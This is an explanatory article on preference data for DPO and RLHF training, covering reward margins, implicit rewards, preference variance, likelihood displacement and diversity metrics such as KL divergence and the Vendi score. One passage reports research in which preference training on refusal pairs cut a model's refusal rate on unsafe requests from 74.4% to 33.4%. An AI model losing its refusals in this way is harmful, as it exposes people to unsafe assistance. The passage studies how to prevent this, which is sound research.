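# How to measure diversity in preference data and whether it drives alignment gains

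## Preference pairs and how training uses them

Preference data consist of preference pairs, each containing a prompt and two responses. A person or a language model compares the responses and labels the preferred one "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers use these pairs late in a language model's training, once it can already predict text and follow instructions, to make its responses more like those people prefer. Public datasets hold tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, and two datasets of equal size can yield very different models.

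In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on pairs built from the same prompts, changing only the rule for pairing responses. The starting model scored 8.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers. Random pairs added 7.7 percentage points. Pairing the best of 30 responses with the worst added 28.9 points, while picking the pairs whose outcome was most uncertain added only 2.0 points. Researchers disagree about why the rule matters so much. Some credit the quality gap between the two responses, while others credit the quality of the chosen response, the diversity of the data, or how much each pair can still change the model.

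### One pair

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example. A user asks when to take vitamin D supplements. Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open model, answers in two sentences, suggesting the morning or afternoon and advising the user to ask a professional about the dose. UltraLM-13B, a smaller model, writes three paragraphs that also cover sunlight, meals and other medicines. GPT-4, acting as judge, rates each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it follows the instruction, and gives Falcon a 3 and UltraLM a 5. UltraLM's answer therefore becomes the chosen response and Falcon's the rejected one.

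Most training methods then discard the numbers. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the usual practice is to keep only which response was preferred. A slight preference and a strong one therefore get the same label.

### From preferences to rewards

The standard way to connect such labels to a score is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the probability of a judge preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference:

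P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning. If A's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%. The difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that A wins.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so it treats a pair of excellent answers and a pair of poor ones the same way if the gap is the same. Labels are also noisy where the gap is small. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement rates of 73% for general instructions and 76% for summaries, so a sizeable share of labels would flip if someone else had done the labelling.

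Preference training usually starts from a model that has gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each SFT example is a prompt with one good response, and training raises the probability of that response token by token. The loss, −log π(y|x), uses only the good response y and does not compare it with a worse one. Here π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to y after prompt x.

The older way to train on preference pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward r. They train it by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. They then have the language model generate answers and adjust it to increase the reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point. A constant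 β sets the strength of the penalty.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the fact that the RLHF objective has a known best solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice. But solving the equation for the reward gives

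r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

and the last term is the same for both responses to a prompt. In the Bradley-Terry model, where only the difference counts, it cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, r̂(y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which measures how far training has raised or lowered a response's probability relative to the reference model. The DPO loss for one pair is the reward-model loss with this quantity put in:

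L = −log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected))

To reduce this loss, a training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

β · σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)) · (∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected))

The last bracket raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. If the two responses were identical, their gradients would cancel and the pair would have no effect. The factor β is a constant. The middle factor is a weight between 0 and 1 that differs for every pair. It equals 1 − σ(m), where m = r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected) is the implicit margin.

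When m is −2, meaning the model has the pair the wrong way round, the weight is 0.88. It is 0.5 at zero, 0.12 at 2 and about 0.02 at 4. So a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide implicit margin hardly moves it. Rafailov and colleagues found that this weighting is needed, since a version without it could make the model degenerate. ("Ranks correctly" has a narrow sense here. A positive implicit margin means that training has shifted probability toward the chosen response compared with the reference model. The rejected response may still be the likelier of the two.)

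The implicit margin is different from the external margin, which is the gap in score that a judge or a separate reward model assigns. The external margin does not appear in the formula. Suppose GPT-4 scored one pair 5 against 1, and the model has reached an implicit margin of 4 on it. GPT-4 scored another pair 4 against 3.5, and the implicit margin there is −2. The second pair gets almost fifty times the weight of the first. At the first training step, the model and the reference are the same, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of exactly 0.5, regardless of the judge's scores.

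Some methods restore the external margin. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) requires the implicit margin to exceed a threshold that depends on how strongly the judge preferred the chosen response. Llama 2's developers used a similar term when training their reward model, but according to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing improvements. In plain DPO, an external margin can affect training only indirectly, through which texts end up in the pair and how reliable the label is.

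### Where the responses come from

On-policy responses come from the model being trained, and off-policy responses come from any other source, such as other models, human writers or an old public dataset. The original DPO recipe samples both responses from the reference model, so they are on-policy at the start of training and become slightly more off-policy with every update. Online DPO limits this by sampling and labelling new responses during training. Many practitioners instead download an existing dataset. If they don't have access to the model that produced it, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on the chosen responses to bring the reference model closer to the data.

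The source of the responses and the source of the labels are separate choices, and *DCRM* (2025) classifies preference datasets by both. If both change at once, a comparison can't show which one caused a difference in results. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) avoids this problem by using one small model, PairRM, to label the new on-policy pairs and relabel the old off-policy ones, so a change of labeller could not explain the result.

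Rejection sampling is the usual way to make preference pairs from a model's own output. It involves sampling several responses to a prompt, scoring them and selecting some by a rule, such as taking the best and the worst. The name comes from statistics, where it means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and discarding the draws that fail a test. Lambert uses the term for a simpler procedure that fine-tunes on the top responses alone, so readers need to check what it means in each paper.

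Choosing from more samples gives a better top answer. When Cui and colleagues kept the highest-reward answer out of 16 from UltraLM-13B, instead of taking a single answer, the model's win rate on the first version of AlpacaEval rose from 76.5% to 91.5%. But if the 16 samples are nearly alike, the best and worst differ little.

### UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval 2

Most experiments on this question use UltraFeedback, either the whole dataset or just its prompts. Cui and colleagues took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they randomly chose four models to respond from a pool of 17 that ranged from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. GPT-4 then scored the four responses side by side for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, which produced 255,864 scored responses.

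People usually train on a reduced version of the dataset. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes it as 61,100 training pairs, in which the top-scored response is the chosen one and a random pick from the other three is the rejected one. Because the rejected response is picked at random, the margin between the judge's scores in each pair depends partly on chance.

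Researchers usually evaluate the finished model with AlpacaEval 2. The model answers 805 fixed instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. Judges favor long answers, which distorts the win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the baseline model's own win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be detailed.

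Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets the length term to zero and recomputes the win rate. Under the same two prompts, the baseline's length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where human users vote, from 0.94 to 0.98.

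Judges can have preferences besides length, though. A model trained on GPT-4's labels and then evaluated by a GPT-4 judge may score higher partly because it has learned the GPT-4 family's other preferences.

### Four explanations and one prompt

According to the margin explanation, a model learns more from pairs in which the chosen response is much better than the rejected one. Melikidze and colleagues favour this explanation, arguing that a large gap gives a less noisy signal than a comparison of two strong answers. This margin is external, measured by a judge or a reward model.

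Chosen quality is the absolute score of the chosen response, regardless of the rejected response it is paired with. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that chosen quality matters most, and that wide score gaps between the two responses help mainly because they tend to come with better chosen responses.

Informativeness is how much a pair would change or improve the particular model being trained. The DPO weight captures part of this, but a pair can have a large weight because its label is wrong, and training on it then changes the model without improving it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, conclude that a pair's value depends on the model as much as on the data, since a pair that helps one model can harm another.

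Diversity is the least precise of the four, because the word covers three things. Candidate diversity is how much the responses available for one prompt differ from one another. It varies a lot between datasets. Shen and colleagues found many more near-duplicate pairs in HH-RLHF, whose responses come from a single family of models, than in UltraFeedback. Responses can differ in wording and still be equally good, so researchers measure gaps in preference separately, with statistics such as preference variance.

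Prompt diversity is how widely the prompts range over tasks, topics and difficulty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained models on one UltraFeedback prompt source at a time. Each model did best in at least one test category, so no single source could replace the mix.

Annotator diversity is how much the people or models who label the pairs differ in what they prefer. UltraFeedback has almost none because GPT-4 is its only judge. People differ much more. When Cui and colleagues asked three students to compare 400 pairs, with ties allowed, any two students agreed on only 55% to 58% of them, compared with 33% expected by chance. An agreement rate doesn't show how much of that disagreement is carelessness and how much is real difference in taste, though both contribute.

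The vitamin D prompt shows how these properties move together. Besides Falcon's 3 and UltraLM's 5, GPT-4 gave a 5 to an answer from LLaMA2-70B-Chat and only a 4 to its own. Here are some of the pairs one could make, using the instruction-following scores alone:

| Chosen | Rejected | Chosen quality | Judge margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Falcon-40B | 4 | 1 |
| UltraLM-13B | Falcon-40B | 5 | 2 |
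| UltraLM-13B | GPT-4 | 5 | 1 |
| LLaMA2-70B | Falcon-40B | 5 | 2 |
| LLaMA2-70B | UltraLM-13B | 5 | 0 (tie) |

Replacing the chosen response in the first row with UltraLM's raises chosen quality from 4 to 5 and doubles the judge margin. If UltraLM-13B is the model being trained, the chosen response also changes from off-policy to on-policy. The implicit margin changes too, by an amount that can't be determined from the scores. If the new pair trains a better model, any of the four explanations could account for the result, with candidate diversity as the fourth, since UltraLM's longer answer also differs more from Falcon's two sentences.

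Other swaps change fewer things at once. With Falcon's response rejected, replacing UltraLM's chosen response with LLaMA2's keeps both scores the same but replaces three paragraphs with a greeting and a numbered list. With UltraLM's response chosen, replacing Falcon's rejected response with GPT-4's keeps the chosen score at 5 and halves the margin, but it also raises the rejected score. The margin is the chosen score minus the rejected score, so no experiment can change it while holding both scores fixed.

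## Measuring the gap between responses to one prompt

Margins measure how much two responses to a prompt differ in quality, while edit distance and embedding similarity measure how much their text differs. Each measure needs different models and fails in different ways, so two papers that both select "large-gap" pairs may end up with quite different data.

### Judge scores and reward models

The margin that requires no extra computation is the difference between scores already in the dataset. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the judge's score for the rejected response from its score for the chosen one, and defines pairs with a small difference as hard. But about half of UltraFeedback's pairs differ by less than 1.0, and a judge that rounds to whole points can create or erase a difference of that size.

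Averaging a judge's scores over several calls gives a finer scale than a single call does. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) scores each response this way and counts a tie between two responses as an error. Averaging removes only random error, so a judge that favours long answers will still favour them.

The external reward margin uses a reward model r instead of a judge:

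m_ext = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

The reward margin is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. Computing it takes one pass of the reward model per response and no access to the model being trained. Some papers use the margin's absolute value, which is risky when the labels came from a source other than the reward model. If the reward model disagrees with a label, the margin is negative, and taking the absolute value makes the pair look like one with a clear, correct label.

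Reward models can also score the same pair differently. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) took pairs selected for having the widest margins under one strong reward model and rescored them with a second model of similar benchmark accuracy. Some of these pairs were ambiguous under the second model's scores.

Picking the highest- and lowest-scoring responses amplifies this noise. Suppose several responses are equally good, and the reward model adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. The highest and lowest scores will differ by about 2 on average with four responses, and by about 4 with 30. A pair with a large observed margin is still less likely to be mislabeled than a pair with a small one, but the margin usually overstates the true gap.

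Margins from different reward models aren't directly comparable either, because their scores cover different ranges. A rule like "keep pairs with a margin above 2" means nothing until someone names the reward model. Deng and colleagues handle this by clipping each margin to a range, rescaling it linearly to a number between 0 and 1, and treating the result as the probability that the label is right. They then combine the sources:

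P = ∏Pᵢ / (∏Pᵢ + ∏(1 − Pᵢ))

Two sources at 0.9 give a combined probability of 0.99, while one at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give 0.5. The formula assumes the sources make independent errors, which is doubtful for reward models trained on similar data. The ends of each range are also tuning parameters, so the "probabilities" are rough.

### The implicit margin

Computing the implicit margin, m_imp = r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected), takes four forward passes per pair and two models, one from before preference training and one from after. The margin is zero for every pair before training starts, so selecting data in advance requires margins from models that have already been trained. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used a Llama 3 model that had already gone through DPO, together with its SFT checkpoint, to choose data for a different model.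 Deng and colleagues trained small models on 2,000 random pairs and found that the margins from their 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models correlated strongly. This suggests that one model's margins can reasonably be used to select data for another, at least within one model family.

Implicit and external margins, however, barely correlated in any of the four datasets that Deng and colleagues examined. Some pairs with a high implicit margin had a strongly negative external one. Which pairs count as having a large margin therefore depends on whether the implicit or external margin is used.

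A small implicit margin can mean that the model is unsure. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested this using the reward model PairRM as ground truth. As expected, implicit rewards agreed with PairRM less often in the subsets with the smallest margins (54% to 55% of pairs) than in those with the largest (61% to 63%), but even the large-margin rankings often disagreed with it.

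A negative implicit margin is harder to interpret because it can mean either that the model has not learned the preference yet or that the label is wrong. Qi and colleagues rank pairs from the lowest signed margin to the highest, so negative margins come first. They justify this by saying that the DPO weight peaks at a margin of zero, but that is true only if no margin is negative.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, give an example. A reward model preferred a wrong answer to the correct one by 6.2, while the language model's implicit margin was −5.5, meaning that it favoured the correct answer. Subtracting the implicit margin from the external one gives 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so a mislabelled pair looks like excellent training data. Huang and colleagues instead propose "alignment potential",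 which subtracts the absolute values:

M_AP = |m_ext| − |m_imp|

The bad pair now scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. But the correction also lowers the score of a pair where the reward model is right and the language model is confidently wrong, an error that training ought to fix. The ranking also depends on β. As β approaches zero, it becomes a ranking by the external margin alone, and when β is very large, the implicit margin determines it.

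Implicit rewards are also sensitive to wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same UltraFeedback data. The implicit models were less robust when the test responses were paraphrased or translated, although they did as well or better on maths and code. Raising the implicit reward of one response can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or lower it. The earlier *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that DPO's implicit reward consistently did worse than an explicit reward model.

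The other weakness is that the implicit reward depends on response length. Its log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so tiny changes per token can add up to a large reward for a long response. Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens whose log-probabilities each rose by 0.01, and the rejected one has 100 tokens whose log-probabilities each rose by 0.02. The totals are 4 and 2, so the margin is positive. Dividing by length gives 0.01 and 0.02, which makes the margin negative. Yang and colleagues found that this normalisation considerably changed the ranking of pairs across a dataset but did not improve the models they trained.

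### Similarity between the two texts

Two responses can have nearly identical text and still differ greatly in quality. "Take one tablet every 24 hours" and "Take one tablet every 2 hours" differ by a single character, and the second could be dangerous. Conversely, a sonnet and a limerick about rain may share almost no words and answer a request for a poem equally well.

Benchmarks for reward models test both cases. RM-Bench, as *RightDiff* (2026) describes it, checks whether a reward model detects subtle errors or favors a more polished style. The "Ties" subset of *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses prompts with several valid answers. A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one should exceed the spread among the correct ones.

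*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) points out that this rule still allows considerable oversensitivity. If two correct answers score 3.0 and 2.2 and the best incorrect one scores 1.0, the reward model passes the rule. Yet it gives the first correct answer a 69% probability of being preferred to the second, and pairing the two would produce a margin of 0.8 that reflects no difference in correctness.

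Edit distance, the simplest measure of textual difference, is the minimum number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, usually divided by length. It needs no model, but it doesn't distinguish a synonym from a contradiction. Embedding similarity uses a model to turn each response into a vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It can detect paraphrases, but two responses on the same topic can score as similar even when they disagree on the key fact.

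The similarity between chosen and rejected responses matters for DPO partly because of likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the chosen response falls during training. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, so both can fall as long as the rejected one falls faster. In one of Deng and colleagues' runs with a small β, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −400 to −1,400 and that of the rejected ones from −600 to −4,600. The gap grew from 200 to 3,200 while the model began to produce repeated or chaotic text.

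In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) reproduced displacement with one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. In their explanation, the update follows the difference between the vectors for the two preference words. If those words are similar, much of what they share cancels out, and what remains can point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

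For longer responses, they derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. A language model produces a hidden vector at each token position. If H⁺ is the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and H⁻ the sum over the rejected one, then

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

The first term is the inner product of the two sums, and the second is the squared length of H⁺. A higher score means the two responses are more similar in the way that matters for displacement. Computing the score takes a forward pass over the data, and the result depends on the model.

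To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Chosen responses always lost more probability in subsets with higher CHES scores. Edit distance and the inner product of the final hidden vectors didn't predict displacement, which is fairly strong evidence against using simple text similarity to find the pairs that cause displacement.

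The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs sampled from the model itself. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented this drop and raised refusals more than adding an SFT term to the loss did.

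CHES has its own length bias because nearly all inner products between hidden vectors are positive, so a longer rejected response adds positive terms and raises the score. The filtering therefore used a normalised version. A pair with a high score may still be harmless, because the lost probability may go to equally good responses. Another remedy is to add an SFT term to training. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), this largely suppressed the decline in the probability of chosen responses, though there was no run without the term for comparison.

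Dissimilar pairs can also cause problems. *MCCE* (2025), which used DPO to search for better molecules, found that the training loss oscillated badly until the researchers filtered for pairs with similar structures. The experiment measured the stability of the loss rather than displacement, and molecules are very different from chat responses, so the result limits how far Razin and colleagues' advice generalises more than it contradicts that advice.

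### Preference variance

A margin describes one pair. Preference variance (PVar), which Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, introduced, describes a prompt before anyone has chosen a pair. Draw two responses independently from the model, and let p be the probability that the first is preferred to the second. PVar is the variance of p over all such draws:

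PVar[x] = Var(p(x; yᵢ, yⱼ)), with yᵢ and yⱼ drawn from π(·|x)

Any two responses can come up in either order, and the values of p for the two orders add up to 1, so the mean of p is 1/2. PVar is therefore the average squared distance of p from 1/2. It is zero if p is 1/2 for every pair, and it can't exceed 0.25.

The definition uses implicit rewards, which change throughout training. In practice Guo and colleagues sample five responses from the starting model and score them with a fixed external reward model. With n responses, their estimate is

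PVar[x] ≈ 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σ (σ(r(yᵢ) − r(yⱼ)) − 1/2)², summed over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j

Take four responses with rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Of the six possible pairs, three differ by 1, two by 2 and one by 3. The better response wins with probability 0.731, 0.881 and 0.953 respectively, and the squared distances from 1/2 are 0.053, 0.145 and 0.205. Their average is (3 × 0.053 + 2 × 0.145 + 0.205) / 6, or about 0.109. Other sets of rewards show how PVar and the best-worst margin differ:

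| Rewards of four responses | Best-worst margin | PVar |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0, −1 | 3 | 0.109 |
| 2, 2, −1, −1 | 3 | 0.137 |
| 2, 2, 2, −1 | 3 | 0.102 |
| 4, 2, 0, −2 | 6 | 0.191 |
| 20, 0, 0, 0 | 20 | 0.125 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first three sets have the same margin but different PVar, because PVar uses every pair and the margin uses only the extremes. A single outlier of 20 raises the margin greatly but PVar only a little, since a preference probability can't exceed 100%. PVar still depends on the reward model's scale. Doubling the rewards in the first row leaves the ranking unchanged but raises PVar from 0.109 to 0.191. Noise in the reward model also affects PVar. Five different answers with equal rewards get a PVar of zero.

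### What the gradient bound proves

Guo and colleagues prove that a prompt with low PVar can produce only a small DPO gradient:

‖∇L(x)‖ ≤ 8β|y|γ · PVar[x]^(1/3)

Here |y| is the maximum response length, and γ limits how fast the model's raw next-token scores can change with its parameters. The gradient is an average, over pairs, of β(1 − p) times the difference between the two responses' log-probability gradients. The proof draws both responses independently from the model and splits the pairs at a threshold c.

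In the first group, p lies within c of 1/2. If p were exactly 1/2, all pairs would have the same weight and their gradients would average to zero, since each response is equally likely to come first. The average gradient therefore comes only from p's deviation from 1/2, and this group contributes at most 4β|y|γ · c. The other group contains the pairs with clearer preferences. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a variable can be far from its mean, caps their share of the total at PVar/c², so they contribute at most 4β|y|γ · PVar/c². The sum of the two limits is smallest when c = (2 · PVar)^(1/3), which gives 7.56β|y|γ · PVar^(1/3). Guo and colleagues round the constant up to 8.

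This is an upper bound, so it rules out large gradients for low-PVar prompts but doesn't guarantee them for high-PVar prompts. Large gradients also aren't always useful. If the reward model misranks the responses, a high-PVar prompt can push the model strongly in the wrong direction.

A more basic problem with applying the bound to real training is that the proof doesn't include labels. At the first step of DPO, every implicit reward is zero, so p is 1/2 for every pair, PVar is zero for every prompt, and the bound implies that the gradient is zero. But in actual training the preferred response always takes the "chosen" position, so the two gradients don't cancel and the model learns from the first step. If the labels were drawn at random from the labeller's preference probabilities, near-ties would often receive opposite labels that cancelled out, and the labeller's own PVar would limit the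 first step. A reward model that always marks the higher-scoring response as chosen removes that cancellation.

A second theorem links the gradient to the PVar that people estimate in practice, by adding error terms inside the cube root. One of these terms is twice the largest disagreement between the implicit and external rewards on any possible response. PVar never exceeds 0.25, so a disagreement of 0.125 on a single response is enough to make the bound uninformative. Guo and colleagues argue from their training results that the errors are small enough in practice. The evidence for selecting high-PVar prompts therefore comes from those results rather than from the theorems.

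### Scale, label noise and information content

Earlier, in 2024, Shen and colleagues proposed three metrics for whole datasets and tested them by training reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets.

The first metric, scale, measures how much accuracy improves as the training set grows. On held-out pairs, SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, gained the most, at 2.4% to 4.7% each time the training set doubled. On the broader RewardBench tests, extra data often left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, and training on 10,000 SafeRLHF pairs could work better than training on 140,000 HH-RLHF pairs.

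To measure robustness to label noise, Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs. With 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. The flips pulled predicted probabilities towards 0.5 but mostly didn't change which response ranked higher, and accuracy depends only on that ranking. Margins change much more. If a response truly wins 95% of the time, flipping 30% of labels makes it appear to win 68% of the time, which shrinks the Bradley-Terry margin from 2.9 to 0.75. Two reward models can therefore have almost the same accuracy but very different margins and PVar values.

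The third metric, information content, is based on the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two responses. Shen and colleagues called pairs with a similarity below 0.8 "high information" and compared them with random samples of the same size. The smallest reward model often did better with the high-information pairs, while models with at least a billion parameters showed little difference. Shen and colleagues expected the informativeness of a pair to depend on the model being trained, but the metric can't capture this because it measures only how different the two texts are.

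## Measuring variety across responses, prompts and datasets

Measures of variety describe how much texts differ, within one set or between two. Unlike margins and PVar, they don't depend on which response a judge or reward model prefers. Divergences compare two probability distributions, embedding measures compute how spread out a set of texts is in a vector space, and semantic measures count distinct meanings, topics or features.

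Before using any of them, researchers have to decide which texts to compare. Two responses drawn at random from all of UltraFeedback answer the same prompt about once in 85,000 draws, so the average distance across the whole pool almost entirely reflects prompt diversity. To measure candidate diversity, researchers have to compute a score within each prompt and then average the scores.

### Divergence between two distributions

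The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution P is from a distribution Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y))

Suppose 80% of the chosen responses in a dataset use bullet points and 20% don't, while for the rejected responses the shares are 40% and 60%. With natural logarithms, the divergence of chosen from rejected is

0.8 · log(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.6) = 0.555 − 0.220 ≈ 0.33

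Swapping the two distributions gives 0.38, so the order matters. KL is also infinite if P includes an outcome that Q doesn't, which is common when two datasets cover different tasks.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems. It takes the KL divergence of each distribution from the average of the two, here (0.6, 0.4), and then averages the two values. The result is 0.086, on a scale from 0 to log 2 (about 0.69).

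Neither divergence takes account of how similar two categories are. Kernel distances do. The best known, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses a similarity function k:

MMD² = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 · E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are independent draws from P, and q and q′ are independent draws from Q. If k is 1 for two responses in the same format and 0 otherwise, the bullet-point example gives 0.32. If k is instead 0.9 for responses in different formats, it gives 0.032. MMD needs only samples and a similarity function, so it suits comparisons between two datasets whose probabilities are unknown. The Fréchet inception distance also compares two datasets. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) describes it as fitting a Gaussian distribution to each set's embeddings and measuring the distance between the two Gaussians. Researchers developed it for images and later applied it to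 text.

One measure of how off-policy a dataset is is the KL divergence of the data from the current model π. It equals the average of −log π(y|x) over the dataset, which is the SFT loss, minus the entropy of the data, which is unknown. Because the entropy doesn't depend on the model, researchers can use the SFT loss to tell which of two models is closer to a dataset, but they can't reliably tell which of two datasets is closer to a model, since the datasets' entropies may differ. Like the implicit reward, the divergence is also a sum over tokens, so long responses inflate it.

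A difference in style alone can make any of these numbers large. The 0.33 in the example came from bullet points, but correct and incorrect answers in the same proportions would give the same value. If every chosen response opened with "Certainly!" and no rejected one did, KL would be infinite and the Jensen-Shannon divergence would be at its maximum, even if the responses were otherwise identical.

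Rejection sampling shows the same problem more generally. Suppose a rule scores n samples from a model without ties, and the highest becomes the chosen response and the lowest the rejected one. Let u be the share of the model's responses that score below a given response. Selection multiplies that response's probability by n·u^(n−1) among the chosen responses and by n·(1−u)^(n−1) among the rejected ones. The KL divergence of chosen from rejected then works out at

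(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

This is 1 for two samples and 5.5 for four. The formula depends on the number of samples but not on what the rule scores. Barring ties, choosing the longest of four responses and rejecting the shortest gives 5.5, as does choosing the most accurate and rejecting the least accurate.

A divergence also measures how much the chosen and rejected distributions differ, but not which responses are more common in each, whereas DPO's solution depends on the ratio between the two. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) works out which distribution of rejected responses would lead DPO to a given target when the chosen responses come from the reference model. For example, if there are two kinds of response, the reference model produces them equally often, β = 1 and the target is (0.8, 0.2), then the rejected responses have to follow (0.2, 0.8). If they followed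 (0.8, 0.2) instead, the KL divergence of chosen from rejected would still be 0.22, but training would move the model to (0.2, 0.8), the reverse of the target.

### How far embeddings spread

The most common embedding measure is mean pairwise cosine distance, which averages 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of texts in the set. Distance to the centroid is the average distance from each text's embedding to the mean embedding.

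The log-determinant starts from the matrix K, whose entries are the similarities between texts. The determinant of K is the squared volume that the vectors span, and the measure is its logarithm. The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng, uses the eigenvalues λ of K/n, where n is the number of texts. They show how the set's variation divides among independent directions, and they add up to 1 like probabilities:

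Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ · log λᵢ)

The idea comes from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy gives an "effective number" of species. The score is 1 if all n texts are identical and n if they are all completely dissimilar.

Two sets of four responses show how the measures differ. The first set contains two pairs of duplicates, with a similarity of 0 between the pairs. Two of its six pairwise distances are 0 and four are 1, so the mean is 0.667. In the second set, any two responses have a similarity of one third, so the mean distance is also 0.667. The eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0 for the first set, and 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6 for the second.

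| Measure | Two pairs of duplicates | Four responses with similarity 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise cosine distance | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Mean squared distance to the centroid | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Log-determinant | −∞ | −0.52 |
| Vendi score | 2 | 3.46 |
| Mean distance to the nearest neighbour | 0 | 0.667 |

For n vectors of length 1, the mean squared distance to the centroid always equals the mean pairwise cosine distance times (n − 1)/n, so it adds no information beyond the pairwise measure.

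The log-determinant detects the duplicates, but a single duplicate makes it minus infinity, however varied the rest of the set is, so researchers add a small constant to the eigenvalues. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.000001, which gives the duplicates a score of −26.2. Large datasets have the same problem even without duplicates. For 10,000 texts with 384-dimensional embeddings, at least 9,616 eigenvalues are zero, so the added constant determines much of the result.

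Another weakness of mean distance is that it levels off as the number of kinds of text grows. A large dataset split evenly among two, four or eight unrelated kinds of text has a mean distance of about 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875, but a Vendi score of 2, 4 or 8. The Vendi score also reflects balance, so a dataset with 90 copies of one text and 10 of an unrelated one scores 1.38.

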